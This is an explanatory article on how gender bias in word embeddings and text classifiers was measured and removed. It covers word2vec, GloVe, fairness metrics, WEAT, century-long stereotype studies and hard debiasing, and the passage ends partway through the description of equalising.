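# Gender bias in word embeddings and text classifiers: how it was measured, what removing it achieved, and what later fairness work learned

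## Word embeddings, text classifiers and the meanings of gender bias

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its word vector. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar lists. Other programs then look words up in the table for tasks that range from web search to reading CVs. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, showed that a popular embedding trained on news articles reproduced the stereotype in their title. Since then, researchers have argued over how to measure gender bias in embeddings and in text classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories), whether it can be removed, and how removing it affects the people these programs assess.

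### Learning vectors from text

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words, an observation now known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with counts from Wikipedia. "Pie" occurs 442 times near "cherry" and 60 times near "strawberry", but only 5 times near "digital", while "computer" occurs 1,670 times near "digital" and twice near "cherry". The counts for each word form a vector, but an unwieldy one, with a number for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. Word2vec and GloVe compress the same information into a few hundred numbers per word.

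Word2vec came out of Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described one version that predicts a word from its neighbours and another, skip-gram, that predicts the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram starts by giving every word two random vectors, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour. The program then slides a window along the text and compares the central word's vector w with a neighbour's vector c by their inner product, w·c: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Turning that into an exact probability would mean comparing w with the whole vocabulary at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore substituted an easier task, negative sampling, in which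 the program must tell the real neighbour from a few random words. For each real pair it adjusts the vectors so as to raise

log σ(c·w) + Σ log σ(−r·w)

where r runs over the random words (two to five of them for a large corpus) and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term grows as w lines up with its real neighbour, the second as w turns away from the random words. Words with similar contexts feel the same pulls, and their vectors converge, as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) explains. "Nurse" and "midwife" can end up close together without ever sharing a sentence.

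GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, developed at Stanford, starts from the counts themselves. The program goes through the corpus once and tabulates X(i,j), the number of times word j occurs near word i. It then searches for word vectors w, neighbour vectors c and a constant b for each word and each neighbour such that

w(i)·c(j) + b(i) + b(j) ≈ log X(i,j)

for every pair that occurs at all, with less weight on rare pairs. The logarithm is there because of ratios. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable, while for "water" and "fashion" the ratio stayed close to 1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" captures this contrast. Put "she" and "he" in their place and the difference captures which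 words keep company with one pronoun more than with the other. Nobody has to tell the program that gender exists.

These differences are surprisingly regular. In word2vec-style vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector closest to "queen". The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes the GloVe vectors, likewise expects man–woman, king–queen and brother–sister to have roughly equal differences. This regularity lets researchers speak of a gender direction, the line in an embedding along which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ most consistently.

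Both methods give each word one fixed vector, whereas newer language models compute a new vector each time the word occurs. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text (the 2014 vectors had no entry for "covid"). They argue that fixed vectors remain useful where data or computing power is scarce, or where someone wants to understand what a model is doing.

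### Length, cosine and projection

Cosine similarity, the standard measure of how alike two words are, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposites. For vectors of length 1 it equals the inner product; for other vectors, the inner product must be divided by both lengths. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers per word, and training gave "nurse" the vector (7, 24), whose length is √(7² + 24²) = 25. Bolukbasi and colleagues, following common practice, divide every vector by its length to give it length 1, which turns "nurse" into (0.28, 0.96). If "she" is (0.6, 0.8) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity of "nurse" with "she" is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936, and with "he" it is −0.168 + 0.768 = 0.600.

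"Nurse" is fairly close to both pronouns in this example. Bolukbasi and colleagues say that closeness to "woman" is not in itself a bias, since "nurse" is also somewhat close to "man" and all three words refer to humans, but that unequal distances suggest bias. Subtracting "he" from "she" isolates the inequality and gives (1.2, 0), which scales to a gender direction of (1, 0) with length 1. A word's inner product with that direction is its projection, which measures how far along the direction the word lies. "Nurse" has a projection of 0.28, on the "she" side. A "surgeon" at (−0.28, 0.96) would lie equally far out on the "he" side and share with "nurse" a second coordinate that might stand for medicine. A word with projection 0 is equally similar to both pronouns. The arithmetic is the same with 300 numbers per word, but no single coordinate then stands for gender, and researchers have to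 estimate the direction from pairs of words.

### Text classifiers and proxies

A simple text classifier looks up the vector of each word in a text, averages the vectors, and takes the inner product of the average with a list of weights. It answers yes if the resulting score passes a threshold. Training sets the weights from examples with known answers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that an embedding lets the classifier handle words missing from its training examples, provided that the examples contained words with similar meanings.

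The same mechanism can make the classifier's decision depend on gender. If most of the surgeons in the training examples are men, the weights may gain a component along the gender direction, and each word in a new text then shifts the score according to its projection onto that direction. The word "softball" could lower a surgeon's score even if it appeared in no training example.

Deleting names and pronouns, the obvious remedy, leaves proxies, which are other features that let a program guess gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia in which "husband" appeared significantly more often in articles about women, and "baseball" in articles about men. One such word is weak evidence of gender, but a biography may contain dozens. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had already criticized the policy of ignoring sex or race, which they called "fairness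 through blindness". They called the information that remains in other features a "redundant encoding". Their example was a study that used the preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, which would have worked even if that field had been deleted from his own profile.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this worry into a test by training a program to predict the protected attribute from everything else in the data. Their reasoning starts from a rule of thumb in US employment law, under which a selection process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is at most 80% of another's. Suppose an employer accepts 50% of men and 40% of women. Guessing "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone rejected would be wrong for 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The average error is 45%, compared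 with 50% for a coin toss, so the decision itself weakly predicts gender. If no program can predict gender from the remaining data with an error as low as 45%, then no decision based on those data can accept 50% of men and only 40% of women. Later researchers apply the same idea to a model's internal vectors and call the classifier a probe.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Long before computer scientists took an interest, the law distinguished explicit discrimination from rules that appear neutral but disadvantage one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, from which Feldman and colleagues trace the American doctrine, the Supreme Court stopped a company from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and high-school diplomas. The company's rule did not mention race, but the qualifications largely correlated with it. European Union legislation likewise covers an "apparently neutral"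 practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, as *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) notes.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, applied the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination to automated decisions. In their usage, direct discrimination comes from rules that explicitly burden a protected group, and indirect discrimination comes from rules that impose the same burden, intentionally or not, without mentioning the group. They showed that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available.

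*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the longer account by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, uses a hypothetical example to show how census data can reveal a racial disparity in credit records that omit race. In New York as a whole, 25% of people have a bad credit rating, but in one neighbourhood 95% do, and the census shows that 80% of its residents are black. Of every 100 residents, only 5 do not have a bad rating. Even if all 5 are black, 75 of the 80 black residents have a bad rating. That is about 94%, more than 3.7 times the citywide rate.

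### Measuring the fairness of a classifier

Three quantities recur in research on classifiers. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that the decision be independent of group membership: the classifier says yes to the same share of women as of men. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, looks only at people who really belong to the class in question. Writing Ŷ for the classifier's answer, Y for the truth and A for gender, it requires

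P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of actual members whom the classifier identifies as members. The true-positive-rate gap is the women's rate minus the men's, and equal opportunity holds when the gap is zero.

Consider a classifier that reads biographies and decides whether each person is a surgeon. The counts are invented.

| | Women | Men |
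|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Surgeons, recognised | 50 | 240 |
| Surgeons, missed | 50 | 60 |
| Others, wrongly labelled surgeons | 50 | 40 |
| Others, correctly labelled | 850 | 660 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 80% |
| Share labelled surgeons | 10% | 28% |

The classifier makes exactly 100 mistakes about each gender, so overall accuracy shows no problem. Yet it recognizes 50% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, a gap of −30 percentage points. Only a tenth of the women are surgeons, so the 50 it misses are far outnumbered by the 850 easy, correct classifications of other women. Averaging over occupations can hide just as much. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, imagine a system that links women to "secretary" correctly 60% of the time and to "doctor" 20% of the time, with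 the figures reversed for men, so that the average is 40% for both genders.

The classifier in the surgeon example also violates demographic parity, but so would a flawless classifier, which would label 10% of the women and 30% of the men as surgeons. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious defect of demographic parity. They repeat another objection from Dwork and colleagues, that an employer can satisfy parity by choosing qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportions. This can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few women, and the women's poor results may then seem to justify further prejudice.

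Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it assumes that the recorded labels are correct. It is easy to check whether someone is a surgeon, but a record of whether someone was a good employee may depend on the opinion of a prejudiced manager. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity when biased measurement has made the labels unreliable. Closing the gap can also require data on group membership, which blindness discards. Hardt and colleagues, for example, use that data to set a separate threshold for each group.

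### Association, stereotype and harm

"Bias" can mean several things here, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. One meaning is a statistical association, such as a higher cosine similarity between "nurse" and "she" than between "nurse" and "he". Some associations, like that of "brother" with "man", are true by definition. Associations also don't simply reflect how often two words appear together. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers don't state the expected gender, but the vector for "nurse" is still closer to the female words because it also depends on the other words that appear around "nurse".

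A stereotype is a belief that many people hold about a group, and the geometry of an embedding cannot establish that anyone holds it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore asked American crowd workers which of the embedding's associations reflected stereotypes. The workers judged that the pair "sewing" and "carpentry" did. The pair "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" differs in gender just as clearly, but it appears among the appropriate pairs.

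The same paper gives a hypothetical example of how a biased embedding could harm someone. A user searches for a computer science student at a university whose directory holds 127 nearly identical pages. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine ranks John's page above Mary's, which makes Mary less likely to be found. Showing that embeddings cause such harm in practice takes separate evidence. A stereotype in an embedding may never affect a decision if the classifier gives it no weight. Conversely, a classifier that marked down volunteers for an ovarian cancer charity would harm women through an association that isn't a stereotype. Sun and colleagues, using a distinction from Crawford, would class Mary's loss as allocation bias, the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. They also recognise representation bias, which detracts from a group's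 social identity, and they count stereotyped associations in an embedding as an example. On that view, the embedding is already biased before anyone uses it in a search engine.

Fair-classification research offered little help with word embeddings. Its formulas require a protected attribute for each person and a decision about that person, and the remedy in Dwork and colleagues' paper also requires a measure of how similar two individuals are for the task at hand. The rows of an embedding are words. A word such as "nurse" has no gender, is not the subject of a decision and has no correct outcome, and whoever publishes the embedding cannot know whether it will be used to rank web pages or screen CVs. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and borrowed the older vocabulary, crediting Pedreschi and colleagues. They use "direct bias" for cases where a word that should be gender-neutral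 is closer to words for one gender than to words for the other, and "indirect bias" for cases where two neutral words, such as "receptionist" and "softball", are similar partly because both are stereotypically linked to the same gender.

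## 2015 to 2017: finding and measuring gender stereotypes in word embeddings

In October 2015, nine months before Bolukbasi and colleagues released their paper, the historian Ben Schmidt tried to work out what language would look like without gender in *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015). He trained a skip-gram embedding on about 14 million student reviews from Rate My Professors. He then subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and listed the words furthest in each direction along the resulting line. "Jerk" was on the men's side, and "ditzy", "flighty" and "goddess" were on the women's.

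Schmidt then took gender out of the whole vocabulary with an operation called vector rejection. If g is a direction of length 1, rejection replaces each word vector w with

w − (w·g)g

so that nothing of w remains along g. In an embedding of old newspapers, rejecting "cashier", "depositors" and "check" from "bank" left a vector whose nearest neighbour, apart from "bank" itself, was "river". With the teacher reviews, Schmidt rejected the difference between "he" and "she" and then the difference between "man" and "woman".

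Before the change, the twenty words nearest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, the nearest word was "he", and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. "Professor" had also replaced "teacher". Schmidt suggests that this may be because women hold more junior teaching posts or because students are less willing to call a woman "professor", but the vectors can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

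He also used the altered embedding to find what he called gendered synonyms, pairs of one masculine and one feminine word that become each other's closest match once gender is removed. The list of 377 pairs starts with "he" and "she" and soon includes "genius" and "goddess", "surgeon" and "nurse", and "philosopher" and "sociologist". Some pairs, such as "hieroglyphics" and "rosetta", look like noise. Several feminine words, including "unprofessionally", "invasive" and "unsafe", had no real counterpart and were all matched to "inappropriate". Schmidt concluded that students have a richer vocabulary for calling women unprofessional than for calling men unprofessional. He wanted to understand gendered language and didn't propose using the altered vectors in software. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who reached the subject independently, wanted to repair embeddings for use in software, so they needed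 measurements that could show whether a repair had worked.

### Analogies and crowd ratings

Their word2vec embedding was trained on Google News articles and had 300 numbers per word. From its 50,000 most frequent entries they kept 26,377 lower-case words and phrases. They projected occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". Ten American crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the projections was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order. The paper calls this strong, though many occupations could still rank differently on the two measures. The correlation with projections from GloVe vectors trained on web pages was higher, at 0.81, so neither news writing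 nor word2vec can be the whole explanation for the pattern.

A standard analogy puzzle supplies three words and leaves the fourth to the program: "he" is to "king" as "she" is to what? Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only "she" and "he" and had their program search for complete pairs. It gave each pair of words x and y the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two vectors. The cosine is high when the step from y to x runs parallel to the step from "he" to "she".

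The threshold δ keeps the two words close enough in meaning to be worth comparing. Without it, the best feminine partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than a random word. The researchers set δ to 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, or an angle of no more than 60 degrees. They also tried an older criterion that compares the length of the difference between the two word vectors as well as its direction, but it produced pairs such as "east" and "west" that have little to do with gender.

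Ten crowd workers judged whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and, separately, whether it reflected a gender stereotype. For 72 pairs, including "queen" and "king", at least five workers called the analogy appropriate. The paper counts 29 pairs as stereotypical. All ten workers saw a stereotype in "midwife" and "doctor", and nine saw one in "nurse" and "surgeon". For "hairdresser" and "barber", six workers called the analogy appropriate and five called it a stereotype.

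The figure of 29 depends on the vote threshold. The paper's text gives the threshold as five votes, but its appendix lists 29 pairs with six or more votes and 38 with five or more. The instructions may also have raised the count, since they gave "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women as an example of a stereotype. The program had picked these 150 pairs from hundreds of millions of candidates because they lined up with "she" and "he". The ratings show that the embedding contains stereotypes that ordinary Americans recognise, but they don't measure how much of the embedding is stereotyped. Researchers later found more basic problems with using analogies as evidence of bias.

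### The gender direction and two measures of bias

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender because words can have other meanings. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and to "grandfather" someone can mean to exempt them from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), one of first names (Mary–John) and four of general words for people, such as woman–man and female–male. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and applied principal component analysis to the ten differences. This technique finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in a set of vectors, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. With ten unrelated vectors, the variation would be spread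 fairly evenly across these directions. Here the first direction accounted for more than half of it, far more than the second, so the researchers used it as the gender direction g.

They tested the individual pairs on two lists of words that crowd workers had proposed, one of words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and one of stereotypes, such as "sewing". Guessing a word's gender by whether it lay closer to "she" or to "he" gave the right answer for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. Daughter–son did slightly better on both lists, but most of the other pairs did somewhat worse, and Mary–John reached only 75% on definitional words. The similar results for she–he on the two lists show that definition and stereotype lie along much the same line. Any repair therefore needs a list, supplied by people, to separate words like "waitress", which should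 stay where they are, from words like "sewing", which should move.

Direct bias also depends on a list. Let N be the set of words that ought to be neutral for the purpose at hand, and |N| the number of words in it. Then

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where the sum runs over every w in N. Taking absolute values stops feminine and masculine words from cancelling out. In the earlier two-number example, "nurse" had a projection of 0.28 and "surgeon" one of −0.28, so with c = 1 their direct bias is 0.28, not zero. The exponent c sets the strictness. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts as 1, however small, which might suit a setting like college admissions where even a slight preference is unacceptable.

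For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, with c = 1, the result was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. The paper gives no baseline, but two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the occupations as a group are less than twice as far from neutral as they would be by chance. The same average could also come from a small tilt in every occupation or a large one in a few, such as "homemaker".

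Indirect bias concerns two neutral words. The researchers compare their similarity before and after deleting the gender component from both. If w⊥ is what remains of w after rejecting g, and v⊥ what remains of v, the share of the similarity that they attribute to gender is

β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥)/(‖w⊥‖‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v)

Dividing by the lengths ‖w⊥‖ and ‖v⊥‖ rescales both remainders to length 1. In an embedding with three numbers per word, the first for gender, "receptionist" might be at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "softball" at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Their similarity is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. Without the first number, the remainders are (0.8, 0) and (0.48, 0.64), each of length 0.8, and their similarity is 0.384/0.64 = 0.6. So β is (0.744 − 0.6)/0.744, or about 19%.

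In the real embedding, the researchers subtracted "football" from "softball" and looked at the occupations furthest out in each direction. These are some of them:

| Occupation | Closer to | Share of similarity attributed to gender (β) |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | softball | −1% |
| bookkeeper | softball | 20% |
| receptionist | softball | 67% |
| registered nurse | softball | 29% |
| waitress | softball | 35% |
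| footballer | football | 2% |
| businessman | football | 31% |
| maestro | football | 42% |

"Pitcher" and "footballer" are close to their sports because of what the words mean, and removing the gender component hardly changes that. The other occupations have no obvious connection to either sport. This pattern is persuasive, but there is no independent measure of how much of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" comes from gender, and Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the true value is hard to obtain. The formula also counts only what lies along g. If gender shapes the vectors in other directions too, as researchers reported in 2019, β doesn't count that part of the similarity as gender.

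The same paper introduced hard debiasing, which deletes the gender component from neutral words. By construction, that brings their direct bias to zero.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A month later, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, a measure that needed no gender direction. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they pair words. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words than to pair insects with them, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an association that people may not report. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. *Science* published the final version of the paper in April 2017.

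WEAT uses four lists of seed words. Two of them, X and Y, hold the targets, for instance eight men's names and eight women's names. The other two, A and B, hold the attributes, for instance eight career words and eight family words. The association of a single word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a runs over A and b over B. The test statistic adds up the associations of the words in X and subtracts those of the words in Y:

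s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

The effect size, d, puts the result on a common scale. It is the average association in X minus the average in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across both lists together.

A permutation test then gives a p-value. The program pools the words of X and Y, splits them into two halves in every possible way, and computes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the fraction of splits that give a larger statistic than the original split into X and Y.

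In a small example with invented numbers, X is "engineer" and "programmer", Y is "nurse" and "librarian", A contains male words and B contains female words. The associations are 0.10 and 0.06 for the words in X, and −0.08 and −0.04 for those in Y. The statistic is the sum for X minus the sum for Y, or 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, which differ by 0.14. The four associations have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of √0.0053, or about 0.073, so d = 0.14/0.073, or about 1.92. When X and Y are the same size, d can't exceed 2.

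Four words can be split into two pairs in six ways, counting which pair comes first. The six statistics are 0.28, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.28. No split has a larger statistic than the observed one, so the formula gives a p-value of zero. Under the more usual convention, which also counts the observed split, the p-value is 1/6, far from significant even though the effect size is close to its maximum. Sixteen words can be split into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways, which allows much smaller p-values.

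Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on the largest published set of GloVe vectors, which the Stanford group had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, which left them little room to choose words that would produce a result. Three of their tests concern gender.

| Test | Effect size in the embedding | p-value | Effect size in people | Participants |
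|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names; career and family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 0.72 | about 39,000 |
| Maths and arts; male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 | about 28,000 |
| Science and arts; male and female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 91 |

Men's names were closer to words like "salary" and "office", and women's names to words like "wedding" and "relatives". Maths and science words were closer to male terms, and arts words to female ones. Word2vec vectors trained on Google News gave similar results, with effect sizes of 1.89 for names, 0.97 for maths versus arts and 1.24 for science versus arts.

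Caliskan and colleagues write that they replicated every stereotype they tested, which is correct for the GloVe vectors. In their supplement, they report one failure with the Google News vectors, where young people's names were no closer to pleasant words than old people's names were (an effect size of −0.08). They point out that this test used few names and that those names were relatively rare in the news.

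The table's figures for people and for the embedding aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the embedding is more than twice as biased as the public about careers. In a study of people, a small p-value means that if the population had no such association, a sample of this size would rarely show one so strong. This justifies generalising from the participants to other people. In WEAT, as Caliskan and colleagues put it, the subjects are words. For the career test, a small p-value means that few other ways of dividing the same sixteen names would produce as wide a gap. It doesn't measure how widely the people who wrote the text shared the association, because the embedding combines all their writing into one set of vectors.

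The effect size in the human studies also differs from WEAT's. It divides a difference in response times by the variation in those times, while WEAT divides a difference in cosines by the variation among a handful of words. A list of very similar words can therefore produce a large effect size (d) from a small difference in cosines. Psychologists had picked the words as clear examples of their categories, not at random from the language, so a significant result applies to those words, and extending it to others is an assumption. Later work found further problems with WEAT's word lists and calculations.

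### Stereotype or statistic

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the embedding with American labour and census statistics. For each of 50 occupations, they computed how much closer its vector lay to female terms than to male terms. The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. For 50 names used by both men and women, the same measure had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

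The vectors therefore contain a fairly accurate record of who does which job, and the two teams differ on whether that should count as bias. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information, which an intelligent system needs, and reserve "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. They expect any system that learns enough language to understand it to pick up historic associations, some of them objectionable, and they recommend explicit rules for what the system may do with them. Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that the gender association of "computer programmer" might be a useful statistic in some applications, but they worry that software will amplify such patterns and advise erring on the side of neutral vectors.

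An embedding can correctly record that most surgeons are men and still harm a woman if a program marks down her application for that reason. The 2017 paper had only suggestive evidence that programs did mark anyone down. It reported that Google Translate rendered two Turkish sentences, both with the gender-neutral pronoun "o", as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." This example shows the stereotype in a product that people used, but it doesn't show that word vectors caused it.

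Caliskan and colleagues went further and suggested that if the statistics of ordinary text are enough to reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test, people may absorb some of their prejudices just by learning to speak. They propose this as a null hypothesis that researchers must rule out before accepting other explanations of prejudice. Their data fit this hypothesis, but they fit the reverse equally well, in which prejudiced people write text that reflects what they already think.

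### A century of stereotypes

If an embedding reflects the attitudes in its training text, embeddings trained on old text should reflect old attitudes. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained these on Google Books and a corpus of historical American English. Like Schmidt, Garg and colleagues were not trying to remove bias from the vectors.

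Their measure is simpler than WEAT. They averaged the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "female", and did the same for men. For each occupation or adjective, they took its distance from the men's average and subtracted its distance from the women's average. A positive score means the word lies closer to the women's average.

They first checked the measure against present-day employment data. In the Google News vectors, the share of women in an occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499). Caliskan and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90, which corresponds to about 81% of the variation. The two teams used different vectors, occupations and formulas, so the strength of the link between embeddings and employment evidently depends on such choices.

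Garg and colleagues then compared the scores with the crowd ratings of occupations from the 2016 study. Among occupations with both ratings and employment figures, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores and the employment figures for 45%. When the team's 2017 preprint included both in one regression, only the ratings remained statistically significant. Occupations that the crowd rated as more feminine than their workforce justified also tended to have vectors that were more feminine than their workforce justified (a correlation of 0.81 in the published version). This is the best evidence from the period that embeddings contain stereotypes beyond accurate statistics. However, the team notes that the crowd workers may not represent the American population.

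The link with employment was weaker in the historical embeddings, though significant in every decade. In the weakest decade, women's share of an occupation accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores. The average score for occupations moved towards neutral from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered more of them. But the published analysis found that in each decade even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the male words, whereas the preprint had reported that these occupations were roughly neutral.

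The ten adjectives most strongly linked to women in 1910 included "charming", "placid" and "delicate"; in 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". Garg and colleagues compared the gender scores of all their adjectives across decades and found the largest shift between neighbouring decades from the 1960s to the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", became more strongly associated with women from the 1960s on, at a rate that would have made them gender-neutral shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change.

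These historical findings are harder to check than the ones about occupations. The best available check was a pair of surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated 230 adjectives as masculine or feminine. The ratings correlated significantly with the embeddings of the same decades but accounted for as little as a tenth of the variation. Results for single words are even less reliable. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most closely linked to women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" rose. In the Google News vectors, however, "hysterical" is more feminine than "emotional". The team also warns that books from 1910 may not reflect what most people thought then, and calls the work exploratory, without claiming to have isolated what caused any of the changes.

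Social scientists have continued to use embeddings in this way. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) translated the three gender tests from the *Science* paper and applied them to vectors for 82 language editions of Wikipedia and for web text in 75 languages. *Sexist textbooks* (2024) analyzes 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries using word2vec and a count of sentences that contain both an occupation and a gendered word. The count is easier to interpret but crude, because it treats "he went to the doctor" as a mention of a male doctor.

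## 2016 to 2018: removing gender from word embeddings

When Schmidt removed gender from every word in his embedding, "he" became one of the words closest to "she". That was useful for finding gendered synonyms, but it would be a serious problem in software that has to distinguish men from women. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "nurse" to be equally close to both pronouns while "father" stayed closer to "man" than to "woman". Hard debiasing, the main method in their 2016 paper, therefore removes the gender component only from words that ought to be neutral, then makes gendered pairs such as "she" and "he" symmetrical. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), by the same group, had described an earlier method that needed only a handful of training examples.

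The method starts from the gender direction g, which the researchers had estimated from ten pairs of words. In its general form, it also accepts sets of three or more words, because biases such as racial or religious ones can involve more than two groups. The program subtracts each set's average vector from the vectors in that set, pools the resulting differences, and finds the directions that account for most of their variation. When the sets are gender pairs such as she–he and only one direction is kept, that direction is g.

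### Choosing the neutral words

Most words are neutral, so it is quicker to list the gendered ones and treat the rest as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with their working vocabulary of 26,377 words and picked out those whose definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, contained one of fourteen words such as "female", "brother" or "wife". They then reviewed the several hundred candidates by hand. They removed "mating" because its definition mentions both a male and a female, but the word isn't specific to either. They removed "vest" because people of any gender can wear one, even though WordNet defines it as a men's undergarment. With web search in mind, they counted doubtful cases as neutral.

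This left 218 gender-specific words. The choice of words was partly subjective, according to the paper. The list includes "beard" and "estrogen", although some women have beards and men produce some estrogen. It also includes "deer", "lion", "diva" and "barbershop".

The full Google News embedding has 3 million entries, too many to check by hand, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise gender-specific words from their vectors. They ran it on the entries outside the working vocabulary and it found 6,231 more gender-specific words, for a total of 6,449. In tests on the original vocabulary the classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but calling every word neutral would have been right 99.2% of the time. Its F-score, which combines the share of gendered words it found with the share of its finds that were correct, was only 0.63 out of 1. When the researchers gave both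 kinds of word equal weight, accuracy was about 95%. Debiasing removes the gender from any gendered word the classifier misses and leaves the stereotype in any neutral word it wrongly flags.

### Neutralising and equalising

To neutralise a word, the program rejects g from its vector, as Schmidt did, and stretches the remainder back to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Suppose an embedding has three numbers per word and the first stands for gender, so the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0). "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), "she" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" at (−0.6, 0.8, 0). "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.864 with "she" and 0.152 with "he". Setting the first number for "nurse" to zero leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6).

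"Nurse" now has no gender component, but its similarity is 0.48 with "she" and 0.64 with "he". It used to be closer to "she" and is now closer to "he", because the pronouns also differ in their second number and "he" has the larger one. Real embeddings contain differences like this. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is wider than for other gendered pairs. Part of the gap is therefore specific to grandmothers, and deleting g would not remove that part.

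Equalising closes such gaps. The program takes the average μ of the two words in a pair and deletes its gender component, which leaves ν = μ − (μ·g)g. Both words keep ν as their common part and receive equal and opposite amounts of g:

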